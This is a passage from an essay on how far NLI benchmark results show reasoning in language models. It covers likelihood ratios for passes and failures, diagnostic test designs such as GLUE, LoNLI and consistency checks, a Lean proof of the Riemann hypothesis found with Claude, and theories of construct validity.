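Failing a test can also cast doubt on earlier successes. The paper's example is a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests by other instructors. Perhaps the student cheated, or memorised the answers to questions the tutor reused. The failure makes these explanations of the good marks more plausible. BERT's result on HANS casts similar doubt on its success on MultiNLI, because relying on shared words would explain both its wrong answers on HANS and some of its right answers on MultiNLI.

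A model's failure on a test doesn't discredit its successes if something other than the tested ability caused the failure. Some language models miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive text in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as separate letters. *Deflating Deflationism* compares this to a problem of perception. Putting spaces between the letters tests this explanation. If the model then counts correctly, the original error is weak evidence that it can't count.

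Other cases are harder to judge. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash. *Deflating Deflationism* compares this error to the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. In both cases, the altered question seems to trigger the answer to the familiar one.

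Nobody infers from the Moses illusion that people can't understand questions, so it would be unfair to infer from the riddle alone that a model can't reason. But most people recognise their mistake as soon as someone mentions Noah. A model that kept answering "the mother" after being asked to reread the riddle would have a more serious problem.

### What a success can establish

When the claim is that a system can do something at all, success is more informative than failure. One genuine success proves the claim, but no number of failures can strictly refute it, because the next attempt might succeed. Turing similarly held that passing his test was enough and failing it was inconclusive.

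For a success to show an ability, it has to be hard to achieve without that ability. Kaur expresses this with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the system has the ability than if it lacks it. If a capable system would certainly produce the result and an incapable one would do so with probability ε, the ratio is 1/ε. Guessing one of three NLI labels succeeds a third of the time, so one right answer has a ratio of at most 3. Ten right answers in a row have a ratio of up to 59,049 if guessing is the only alternative. If a shortcut also gives all ten answers, the ratio is about 1 and the run is not evidence of the ability.

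Kaur also argues that never seeing a system succeed, however many times one tries, is almost no evidence that it can't. That is plausible for the rare harmful replies Kaur has in mind, which a system might produce only in response to an unusual request. But the claim is too strong for NLI. If a system repeatedly got the simplest pairs wrong, despite clear instructions and time to reason, that would be a good reason to doubt that it could do better.

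### Three imaginary tests

Whether failing or passing tells more therefore depends on how often each result misleads. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

P(ability | pass) = P(pass | ability) × P(ability) / P(pass).

The vertical bar means "given". P(ability) is the prior, the probability that the system has the ability before anyone sees the result. P(pass) is the probability of a pass, counting systems with and without the ability.

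Suppose the prior is 0.30. Test A contains shortcuts but has few auxiliary demands. Test B has no shortcuts but heavy auxiliary demands, such as an awkward answer format. Test C has neither fault. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the ability | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Pass rate without the ability | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the ability after a pass | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
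| Probability of the ability after a failure | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.6 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 1/8 | 1/1.8 | 1/18 |

A hypothetical group of 1,000 systems shows where the figures for test A come from. Of the 300 with the ability, 285 pass, and of the 700 without it, 420 pass. So 285 of the 705 systems that pass (40%) have the ability, compared with only 15 of the 295 that fail (5%).

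On test A, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, as Gardner and colleagues would expect. On test B, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A system that lacks the ability is less than twice as likely to fail test B as one that has it, so a failure leaves it fairly uncertain whether the system has the ability. On test C, both results are strong evidence.

A short calculation gives the general rule. Let *f* be the rate of false passes among systems without the ability, and *m* the rate of false fails among systems with it. A pass supports the ability by a factor of (1 − *m*)/*f*, and a failure counts against it by a factor of (1 − *f*)/*m*. The second factor is larger when

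(*f* − *m*)(1 − *f* − *m*) > 0.

On any useful test, systems with the ability pass more often than systems without it, so 1 − *m* is greater than *f* and the second bracket is positive. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass exactly when false passes are more common than false fails.

Likelihood ratios are more useful to compare here than changes in probability. On test C, a pass raises the probability by 50 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 28, yet by that measure the failure is the stronger evidence. The probability falls by less only because it starts at 0.30 and can't go below zero.

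If researchers could remove the shortcuts from test A without adding new demands, it would become test C. A failure would then be just over twice as strong as evidence, and a pass would be six times as strong. So if contrast sets reduce false passes, as their designers intend, they strengthen positive conclusions more than negative ones, although Gardner and colleagues say such tests can't support positive conclusions.

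Ten passes on independent tests like test A would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 100, but if the same shortcut works on all ten, the last nine passes add almost nothing. SNLI and MultiNLI are far from independent in this sense because their writers followed nearly the same instructions. Repeated failures with one common cause, such as an unexplained label, also add almost nothing after the first.

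Nobody knows the real rates for an NLI benchmark, and they depend on the system as well as the test. For a fine-tuned RoBERTa, MultiNLI is probably more like test A, because the model learns both the answer format and the shortcuts from the training data. For a small prompted model that hasn't learned what "neutral" covers, it may be closer to test B. Much of the dispute over whether failures or successes deserve more weight is about which of these situations is more common.

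### Evidence from outside the test

The prior probability that a system can reason matters as much as the test result, and for some systems other evidence has changed that probability greatly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

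*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check in which all 175,187 files compiled and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

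In Kaur's terms, ε is close to zero here, because a system can guess an NLI label but not a valid proof of this length, and it can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof isn't the work of Claude alone. But it runs to 17 million lines, most of which must have come from the model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

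The proof is evidence that Claude can reason, but not that it seldom makes mistakes, because Lean rejects invalid steps and Claude could have tried many of them before finding valid ones. A low NLI score would therefore be compatible with an ability to reason. Suppose that, because of the proof, the probability that Claude can reason was 0.99 before it took an NLI test. After a failure on test B, the probability would still be 0.98. Even after a failure on test C, it would be 0.85, and by then it would be sensible to ask whether the test had more faults than it seemed to.

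A low score could still reveal a weakness in one area. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model might solve the hardest problems there yet struggle to plan a wedding. NLI items often depend on judgments that a Lean proof doesn't require, such as whether two captions describe the same scene or what a speaker would normally imply.

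*Deflating Deflationism* raises a related difficulty about how finely to divide abilities. The proof nearly settles the broad claim that Claude can reason, but it barely affects the much narrower claim that Claude can judge what ordinary readers would infer from a photo caption. The prior for the narrower claim might still be modest, and a failure on a well-designed test would count heavily against it.

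## How a diagnostic test can support stronger conclusions

Designers of diagnostic tests have tried several ways to get closer to the imaginary test C, which had few shortcuts and few auxiliary demands. Most of these methods make false passes rarer, but some also make false fails more common.

### Sorting items by phenomenon

A simple method is to tag each item with the abilities it depends on, so that an average score doesn't hide failures on a rare construction. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) did this in *GLUE* for a diagnostic set that accompanied their suite of language tasks, the forerunner of SuperGLUE. They made small edits to sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers to turn each one into a pair. They labelled every pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise. The set has about 1,100 items and 33 tags, grouped into word meaning, sentence structure, logic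 and knowledge.

In one pair, the timing of a meeting "has not been set" in the first sentence and "has not been considered" in the second. The second entails the first, since nobody can set a time without considering it, but the first doesn't entail the second. Without "not", the first would entail the second instead. A system that uses only the similarity between the sentences will give the same answer in both directions, so it will get at least one wrong.

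Wang and colleagues scored systems trained on MultiNLI on a scale where guessing gets about 0, like the one for SuperGLUE's diagnostic set. Six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample of 100 items, and the best system scored 28. The same system scored 85 on items tagged for universal quantifiers, such as "all" and "every", but when Wang and colleagues read those items, they found that relying on the word "all" was often enough to get them right. On items like the one about the meeting, where the context reverses the usual direction of entailment, the system scored −3.

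Wang and colleagues warn users to compare models, not categories, on these diagnostic scores. The system scored far higher on quantifiers than on sentence structure, where it scored 35, but the difference may only reflect how many items in each category contain a giveaway word. They also don't expect scores on hand-picked items to reflect performance in practical use.

In a check for artifacts, classifiers that had learned to guess SNLI and MultiNLI labels from hypotheses alone scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, close to chance. This shows that the writing habits of the SNLI and MultiNLI workers don't help a classifier guess the diagnostic set's labels, but the set can still have patterns of its own, as the items with "all" do.

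*Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) points out that FraCaS is also limited by its small size. The GLUE diagnostic set is small too, with only about 33 items per tag, or somewhat more where items have several tags.

### Templates that vary one ability at a time

CheckList (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) is a method for building large diagnostic tests. A researcher writes a sentence with gaps, and a program fills them from lists of names, jobs or adjectives. *LoNLI* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) used this method to create 363 NLI templates covering 17 kinds of reasoning, with 1,000 items from each template. RoBERTa scored 90.2% on MultiNLI but 68.2% on these items, and DeBERTa scored 91.3% and 69.9%. The models did well on word meaning and grammar, but much worse on numbers, spatial reasoning and what speakers imply.

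Comparisons within a single template reveal more than these averages. In one template, the premise is that one person "but not" another has a certain job, and the hypothesis is that the second person has it, so the correct label is always contradiction. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent for some of the jobs, with male and female names.

| Job | Male names | Female names |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0 | 1 |
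| politician | 2 | 35 |
| singer | 49 | 77 |
| doctor | 80 | 77 |
| professor | 92 | 83 |

A reader who understands "but not" will do equally well on items about engineers and items about professors. BERT therefore passed the items about professors without understanding the phrase, and a researcher who had written only one item, about a professor, would probably have missed the problem.

One objection to templates is that their English is unnatural, which might itself cause a system to fail. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* raises this objection to a related group of tests, in which a program generates sentences such as "Big people are rough" from logical formulas. It acknowledges that these tests give researchers more control over the depth of reasoning and the correct answer. LoNLI's sentences are less strange, and two annotators who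 labelled five items from every template agreed closely, so odd English probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

A more serious objection is that models can learn the templates. After training on 2% of the items, or roughly 20 per template, RoBERTa scored close to 100% on the rest. To test whether it had learned anything more general, Tarunesh and colleagues trained it several times, leaving out a different kind of reasoning each time. RoBERTa's average accuracy on the missing kind was only 64.8%, or 70.5% if it had also trained on MultiNLI. A high score on LoNLI is therefore good evidence of reasoning only if the model hasn't trained on similar items, which is hard to establish now that anyone can download the dataset.

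Templates can also repeat a mistake across many items. In one example printed by Tarunesh and colleagues, the premises name two children of Susan and the hypothesis is that she has at least two children, yet the label is contradiction. This may be a misprint, but a real error in a template would mislabel 1,000 items.

### Consistency between a whole and its parts

Asking related questions and checking that the answers are consistent also makes a pass more informative. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) split SNLI hypotheses into "atoms", each containing a single piece of information. One premise describes two young men climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is that two brothers are climbing it to get their Frisbee down. The premise entails the atom that there are two people, but the atom that they are brothers is neutral.

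The label for the whole hypothesis limits the labels for its atoms:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every atom.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one atom.
- If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one atom must be neutral, and the premise must not contradict any.

Srikanth and Rudinger gave six models 1,000 SNLI items and their atoms. They counted a model as consistent on an item if its answers obeyed these rules, whether or not the answers were correct. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

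| Model | Accuracy on whole items | Consistent, all items | Consistent, items it got right | Consistent, items it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 46.9 |

The most accurate model was not the most consistent. About one in ten of GPT-4o's correct answers conflicted with its answers about the parts, but these still count as fully correct in an ordinary accuracy score. Checking consistency also helps in interpreting errors. GPT-4o was consistent on three quarters of the items it got wrong, and some of these errors may reflect a different interpretation of the scene from the annotators'.

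Some of the inconsistency may come from the atoms. A small language model wrote them, and nobody checked that they covered the whole hypothesis. If the atoms for a hypothesis about two brothers didn't mention that the two are brothers, a model could answer every question correctly and still count as inconsistent. Many atoms are also odd sentences, such as "There is a method of cutting grass". *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), a later study with its own atoms, found that the accuracy of four small NLI models was less than one point lower on atoms than on whole sentences.

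Srikanth and Rudinger also tested defeasible inference, where a further sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, people sitting round a table are less likely to be in a work meeting if they turn out to be toddlers. GPT-4o got 92.6% of these items right, well above an earlier human score of 83.6%, but only 77.2% of the questions about atoms. When it misjudged the atom that mattered most, it still got the whole item right 75.5% of the time. This casts some doubt on its superhuman score. However, the questions about atoms were harder to guess, because they had "no effect" as a third possible answer, while the whole items had only two.

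Finally, they measured how often a model got two items both right or both wrong when the items depended on the same fact, such as whether some people are friends. GPT-4o's figure was 88.7%. A model with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would get about 86% (0.926² + 0.074²), so the figure adds little to the accuracy score. Two wrong answers also raise the figure as much as two right ones.

### One ordering problem in two wordings

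*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) counts those two outcomes separately. Its items describe people standing in a line. For four people, the premises might be "Bob is in front of Cleo", "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Cleo is in front of Dan", followed by the question "Is Amy in front of Dan?" The question is always about the people at the two ends of the line, and the correct answer is "yes" half the time.

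Each item has a second version with the same question and answer. This version rewords some premises, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and puts the names and premises in a new order. Unlike most edits in a contrast set, these changes should not affect the answer of a system that follows the meaning. The number of people in an item doubles repeatedly from 4 to 1,024, with 200 pairs of questions for each number of people.

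Every pair has one of three outcomes. Let *R* be the share of pairs on which the model gets both versions right, *D* the share on which it gets both wrong, and *U* the share on which it gets exactly one right. Then

*R* + *D* + *U* = 1,

average accuracy = *R* + *U*/2, and

agreement between the two answers = *R* + *D*.

The accuracies on the two versions, *A*₁ and *A*₂, only narrow *R* to a range, from *A*₁ + *A*₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *A*₁ and *A*₂. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 scored 77.5% on the original wording and 68.5% on the other, so *R* could have been anything from 46% to 68.5%. It was 56.8%. GPT-4.1 got both versions wrong in 10.5% of cases and only one right in 32.7%.

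Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a large *U* doesn't always mean that the wording affected the answers. Jiang and Zhai checked this by sending the original prompts twice. GPT-5-mini gave different answers to 24.9% of the repeated prompts, compared with 32.9% of the reworded ones, so most of its instability could be random. GPT-4.1 changed its answer on only 3.6% of repeated prompts but 12.1% of reworded ones, which is much better evidence that the wording mattered.

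These models answered with little or no reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The table shows its accuracy on each wording and how often its two answers agreed, both as percentages.

| Effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 people | Reworded | Agreement | Original, 2,048 people | Reworded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
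| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4's answers to the two versions agreed most often at low effort, partly because it got both wrong on about a third of the pairs. At high effort, the figures imply that it got both right on about 63% of pairs, both wrong on 4% and only one right on 33%, nearly always the original wording. Testing only the original wording would have given a score of 94% and no reason to suspect a problem.

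### What the ordering results license

For lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort got both versions right more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that it reliably answers questions of this kind, in both wordings, at that setting. It is much weaker evidence that the model can reason through a long chain because, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge, the questions have a shortcut. Amy is always at one end of the line, so one premise placing her in front of somebody shows that she is first. In a line of 1,024 people, a system that uses this shortcut can ignore the other 1,022 premises. Questions about people in the middle of the line would remove the shortcut.

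GPT-5.4's failure with 2,048 people shows that it is unreliable at that length, but not that the length caused the failure. The reworded premises were scattered along the line in the longest items, whereas in the shorter ones they all came from one end. Scattering seems to matter even in short lines, where it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the reworded version from 82.6% to 74.9% when the model answered without reasoning. Testing it at high effort with 1,024 people and scattered changes would help separate the effect of length from that of scattering.

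Some items may also contain errors. A sample prompt that Jiang and Zhai print in full has "Mark is behind Donna" where it should have "Donna is behind Mark", so the premises don't settle the question. Such errors can't be common in the shorter items, because GPT-4.1 got all 200 reworded questions about 16 people right. They could still occur in the 2,048-person items, which were reworded by a different procedure.

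Checking two wordings exposes only the shortcuts that the rewording disrupts. In an earlier version of the test, the list of names at the top of each prompt happened to follow the order of the line. A small Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba) trained on such prompts scored at least 99% on both wordings at every length, and its answers agreed 99.9% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the list, it scored 62.3% and 66.1%. The two wordings had left the order of the list intact. Jiang and Zhai suggest that a test can disturb surface features without its designers knowing which ones a model uses, but this works only if the changes happen to include a feature the model relies on.

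### Whether people would pass

Jiang and Zhai say that a system is competent at ordering only if it answers correctly at every length and in every equivalent wording, and none of the models did. Jiang and Zhai report no human scores, but people would certainly not meet this condition either. Someone reading 1,023 premises in random order would make mistakes even if they understood "in front of", and without pen and paper they might do little better than chance unless they noticed the shortcut.

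The condition is therefore better as a standard of reliability than as a definition of competence. Jiang and Zhai take the term "competence" from Chomsky, but under their condition any error counts against it, even one he would have attributed to performance. They do warn that failing the condition does not show that a model lacks all useful reasoning abilities.

Comparing people and models on problems of the same length would be more useful than asking whether either is perfect. Human participants should have pen and paper if the model can write out its reasoning. At high effort, GPT-5.4 produced an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each question about 2,048 people. If human accuracy also fell when some premises used "behind" and others "in front of", a similar fall in a model would be weak evidence about whether it has the ability.

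### Invented words and languages

A system can pass a test in several wordings and still depend on familiar vocabulary. GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% on the original ordering items, but 70.9% when Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "to the left of" and "to the right of". A small Qwen model trained on other ordering words correctly answered every question that used those words, but only about 56% of the questions that used "in front of".

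Invented words are one way to test for this dependence. A larger Qwen model scored 87.1% on items in which one person was "more zorbic than" another. When the relations were "vorpward of" and "morpward of", accuracy on the reworded items was only 54.6%, even though the prompt explained that the two words were opposites. "More zorbic than" was probably easier because "more" and "than" already show how the comparison works.

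Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) went further in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. To test the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns in their training text, they described whole invented languages to five models without giving any examples. In one experiment, the prompts listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. Some prompts told the model to write an ordinary English story anyway, and others told it that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language. The rare pairs made up about 0.2% of GPT-4o's letter pairs in the first case and 57% in the second. Merely seeing the pairs can't explain that difference, because both kinds of prompt listed them.

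In a harder experiment, models had to translate between two invented languages. The ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, so copying it changes the meaning. Another version replaced letters with numbers and punctuation, and the correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. With reasoning switched on, Qwen sometimes produced exactly the right translation. On the version with numbers, its typical output had a similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o's was 0.06, and two weaker models scored 0.

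An exact match is strong evidence that a model followed the rules, because neither guessing nor relying on familiar word sequences would produce one. A failure shows little, since the hardest version combined about 17 rules and many people would lose track of them. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that some models can sometimes follow such rules by using their meaning, not that the models understand language as people do. Applying a stated rule also differs from judging what follows from a sentence, though it would be hard to apply these rules without drawing some inferences from the instructions.

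### Proofs as well as labels

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* requires models to write a proof that a program can check, rather than only give a label. In the basic task, a model receives premises made of letters and logical symbols and must derive a conclusion step by step. It can't get credit for a lucky guess, and a shortcut that reveals only whether the conclusion follows doesn't help it write the steps.

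However, a proof also requires the model to use a notation correctly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a sound strategy in English but made a mistake in the written proof. It treated "*p* and *q* and *r*" as "(*p* and *q*) and *r*", when the notation groups it as "*p* and (*q* and *r*)". The researchers wrote a second checker to separate such mistakes from bad reasoning. It repairs small errors but rejects steps that don't follow. The table shows some of the results on 400 problems, in per cent.

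| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 |

Across 24 models, the tolerant checker raised scores by an average of 19 points. The best models made few notation errors for it to repair, and the weakest seldom produced a proof that was sound apart from such errors. A reader relying on the strict scores would have underestimated the models in between, because notation is an auxiliary task demand. The strict scores are still the right ones for someone who needs proofs that a standard program will accept.

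The study also found that models often wrote a faulty step in a proof but correctly identified the same step as faulty when given it alone. As with the atoms, testing the parts separately exposed an inconsistency that a single score would have hidden. This inconsistency suggests that some of the faulty steps were lapses in applying rules the models had learned.

A diagnostic test can ask for a proof instead of a label only when the answer is entailment or contradiction. A model can prove an entailment by deriving the hypothesis from the premise, or a contradiction by deriving the hypothesis's negation. For a neutral item, it would have to describe one situation in which the premise and hypothesis are both true and another in which the premise is true but the hypothesis is false. A program could check those descriptions for items written in formal logic, but people would have to judge them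 for items written in ordinary sentences.

### What tighter control gives up

Each of these controls narrows what passing the test shows. The proof problems contain no ordinary words, so a model could solve all of them without being able to tell what a newspaper sentence implies. The ordering task uses real words but involves only one simple relation. The GLUE sentences are closer to ordinary text, so passing that test shows more of the abilities a reader uses. But many of the sentences require several abilities at once, which makes it harder to tell why a system failed.

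Tarunesh and colleagues suggest that a system that did well on LoNLI's logical and numerical items might be useful for building a maths tutor, but not as a general-purpose reasoner, which would also have to deal with space, time and common sense. Even the suggestion about a maths tutor goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because pupils don't write in templates. A system that can work out that Jeff has more coins than Don may still misread a pupil's muddled question about the coins. A test made from real pupils' questions would check for this, but some of the questions would be ambiguous, and people would disagree about the right answers.

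## From a score to a claim about reasoning

A test score shows only how many answers matched the key, however well designed the test is. Inferring "it reasons at human level" from "it scored 92%" takes at least five steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Usual problem with NLI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate | Reliable labels, enough items, and similar results from other reasonable prompts | Disputed labels and sensitivity to the prompt |
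| It would hold on other items of the kind | Results on new items that the system can't have seen | Test items that anyone can download |
| The items measure inference | Checks for shortcuts and auxiliary task demands | Artifacts, word overlap and unexplained labels |
| Inference here stands for reasoning more widely | Results on other kinds of reasoning, and evidence that systems good at one tend to be good at the others | People usually take this for granted |
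| The comparison with people is fair | The same items and comparable instructions for both, and people who are trying | Small samples, majority votes and low pay |

Not every claim needs all five. The claim that a system predicts MultiNLI's labels well needs only the first two, and the claim that it can reason doesn't need the fifth unless it also compares the system with people.

Even a model's score on a benchmark can be uncertain. Min and colleagues reported that GPT-4o scored 91% on MultiNLI, while Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported 81.5%, presumably because the two studies used different prompts or samples. The first score is close to human accuracy and the second is well below it, so neither is a reliable basis by itself for a claim about reasoning.

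Most research has examined the third step, which often fails for models fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI, as it did for BERT on HANS. But the fourth step probably fails most often, because people seldom offer evidence for it. A good score seems to show good reasoning because the task is called "inference", and inference is a kind of reasoning.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They can't directly observe constructs such as reasoning or anxiety, so they measure them through behaviour. A test's construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting its scores as measures of the construct it is meant to measure.

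Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, after a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should check before publishing a test. They proposed placing each construct in a "nomological network", a theory of how it relates to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Researchers then check whether the scores show the relations the theory predicts.

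The two most important checks are for convergent validity, which means that scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity, which means that they correlate less with scores on tests of something else. If MultiNLI measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on syllogisms, and MultiNLI scores should correlate more closely with syllogism scores than with, say, history trivia scores. If they correlated just as closely with trivia scores, they might reflect only how good a model is at benchmarks in general.

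This standard is demanding even for psychologists. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that, as a result, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

The psychologist Samuel Messick holds in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of what the scores mean. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) adds that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it. On this view, a MultiNLI score might be good evidence of how well a model predicts annotators' labels but poor evidence of how well it reasons, so it makes little sense to ask whether MultiNLI itself is valid.

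Michael Kane later turned this view into a procedure in which researchers set out each inference between a score and the conclusion they want to draw, and look for evidence for each one. The five steps above form an argument of this kind. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *ECBD* that American standards for educational testing also define validity as support for particular interpretations of scores.

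A third, stricter account, from Denny Borsboom, requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause differences in scores.

### The argument that benchmarks need a network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. The argument runs roughly as follows:

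1. People who hear that a model can reason understand the word as they would for a person, and expect related abilities to come with it.
2. A benchmark that claims to measure reasoning therefore needs an account of what reasoning is and how it relates to those abilities.
3. Borsboom's account would require showing that reasoning exists inside the model and causes its scores. Research on models' internal workings has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours, such as addition.
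4. Messick and Kane's account concentrates on what people conclude from scores and offers little help in defining the construct. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network.
5. A network defines reasoning by its relations to narrower tasks and other abilities, without assuming that it is a real component of the model.
6. So researchers should design a network before they design a benchmark.

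Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which treats reasoning as a broad capability covering narrow tasks such as continuing number sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Researchers would build and check a benchmark for each task, then combine the scores with suitable weights. They would then test whether the combined scores correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts. If the results conflicted with the theory, they would revise the benchmarks or the relations the theory proposes. NLI could be at most one component of such a score, so even a flawless NLI benchmark would not be enough to measure reasoning.

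The theory describes people, so it may not fit language models. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that Ilić and Gignac tried in 2024 to fit the scores of 591 models to capabilities taken from the theory, and couldn't get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may differ from one for people, but would usually suspect the benchmarks before the theory. That may be right, though a researcher who always blamed the benchmarks would never find out if the theory was wrong.

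The strongest objection is Borsboom's, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that the predicted correlations are at least necessary, since they should appear if reasoning does cause the scores. Even if reasoning does not cause the scores, the correlations partly justify describing models in terms from human psychology.

This reply is a concession that the expected correlations could appear for the wrong reason. For example, SNLI and MultiNLI scores would correlate across models that had all learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Correlations also describe a population of models, while the claim is usually about one model. If a developer trained a single model on the test items, the correlation across thousands of others would barely change, but that model's score would be worthless as evidence. Freiesleben's case for a network is therefore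 convincing for the fourth step, which is about how abilities are related. For the third step, experiments that remove a shortcut and measure the effect are better evidence.

### Measuring construct validity across thousands of models

Kearns tried to find the capabilities behind benchmark scores statistically. The usual method, factor analysis, treats a model's scores **x** as

**x** = *L***f** + **e**,

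where **f** is a short list of unobserved capabilities, *L* contains the weight of each capability in each test, and **e** is error specific to each test. The difficulty with language models is that larger ones do better at nearly everything, so a "capability" that the method finds may be little more than size.

In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, each capability depends partly on the logarithm of a language model's parameter count, and scores rise along an S-shaped curve from the level of guessing towards 100%. Kearns fitted this and simpler versions to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems chosen because earlier models did worse on them than the average person.

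Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared and tended to rise with size. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor, which other researchers had interpreted as a general ability, was a stand-in for size.

The results don't quite show that. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left out size, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. So the curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from the task scores lowered their average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks have a good deal in common besides the effect of size.

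Kearns also tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). One task, which asks when a person could have fitted another activity into their day, accounted for about 70% of the difference. The method is promising, but it hasn't yet been shown to measure capabilities better than the alternatives.

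The most interesting result for NLI is that the second factor had a moderate weight in logical deduction and spotting formal fallacies, but a strong one in detecting sarcasm and judging causes. Nothing in these data looks like a separate capability for deduction. This makes it harder to treat a deduction score as a measure of reasoning in particular, although a different set of tasks might produce different factors.

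Comparing individual items can reveal problems that total scores hide. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,000 items from a test of basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The items formed groups according to the animal in the answer, which they would have no reason to do if the test measured only deduction. Some models apparently preferred certain animals, perhaps because it is more natural to fear a wolf than a mouse. This is direct evidence against the third step for that test. Researchers could run the same analysis on MultiNLI if developers released their models' answers to each item.

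### Conditions for a good benchmark

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, set four conditions for a benchmark of language understanding:

1. Good performance on it should imply reliable performance on the task in the same domain.
2. Its labels should be accurate and unambiguous.
3. It should be large or difficult enough to detect any difference between systems that matters.
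4. It should reveal harmful social biases and not reward them.

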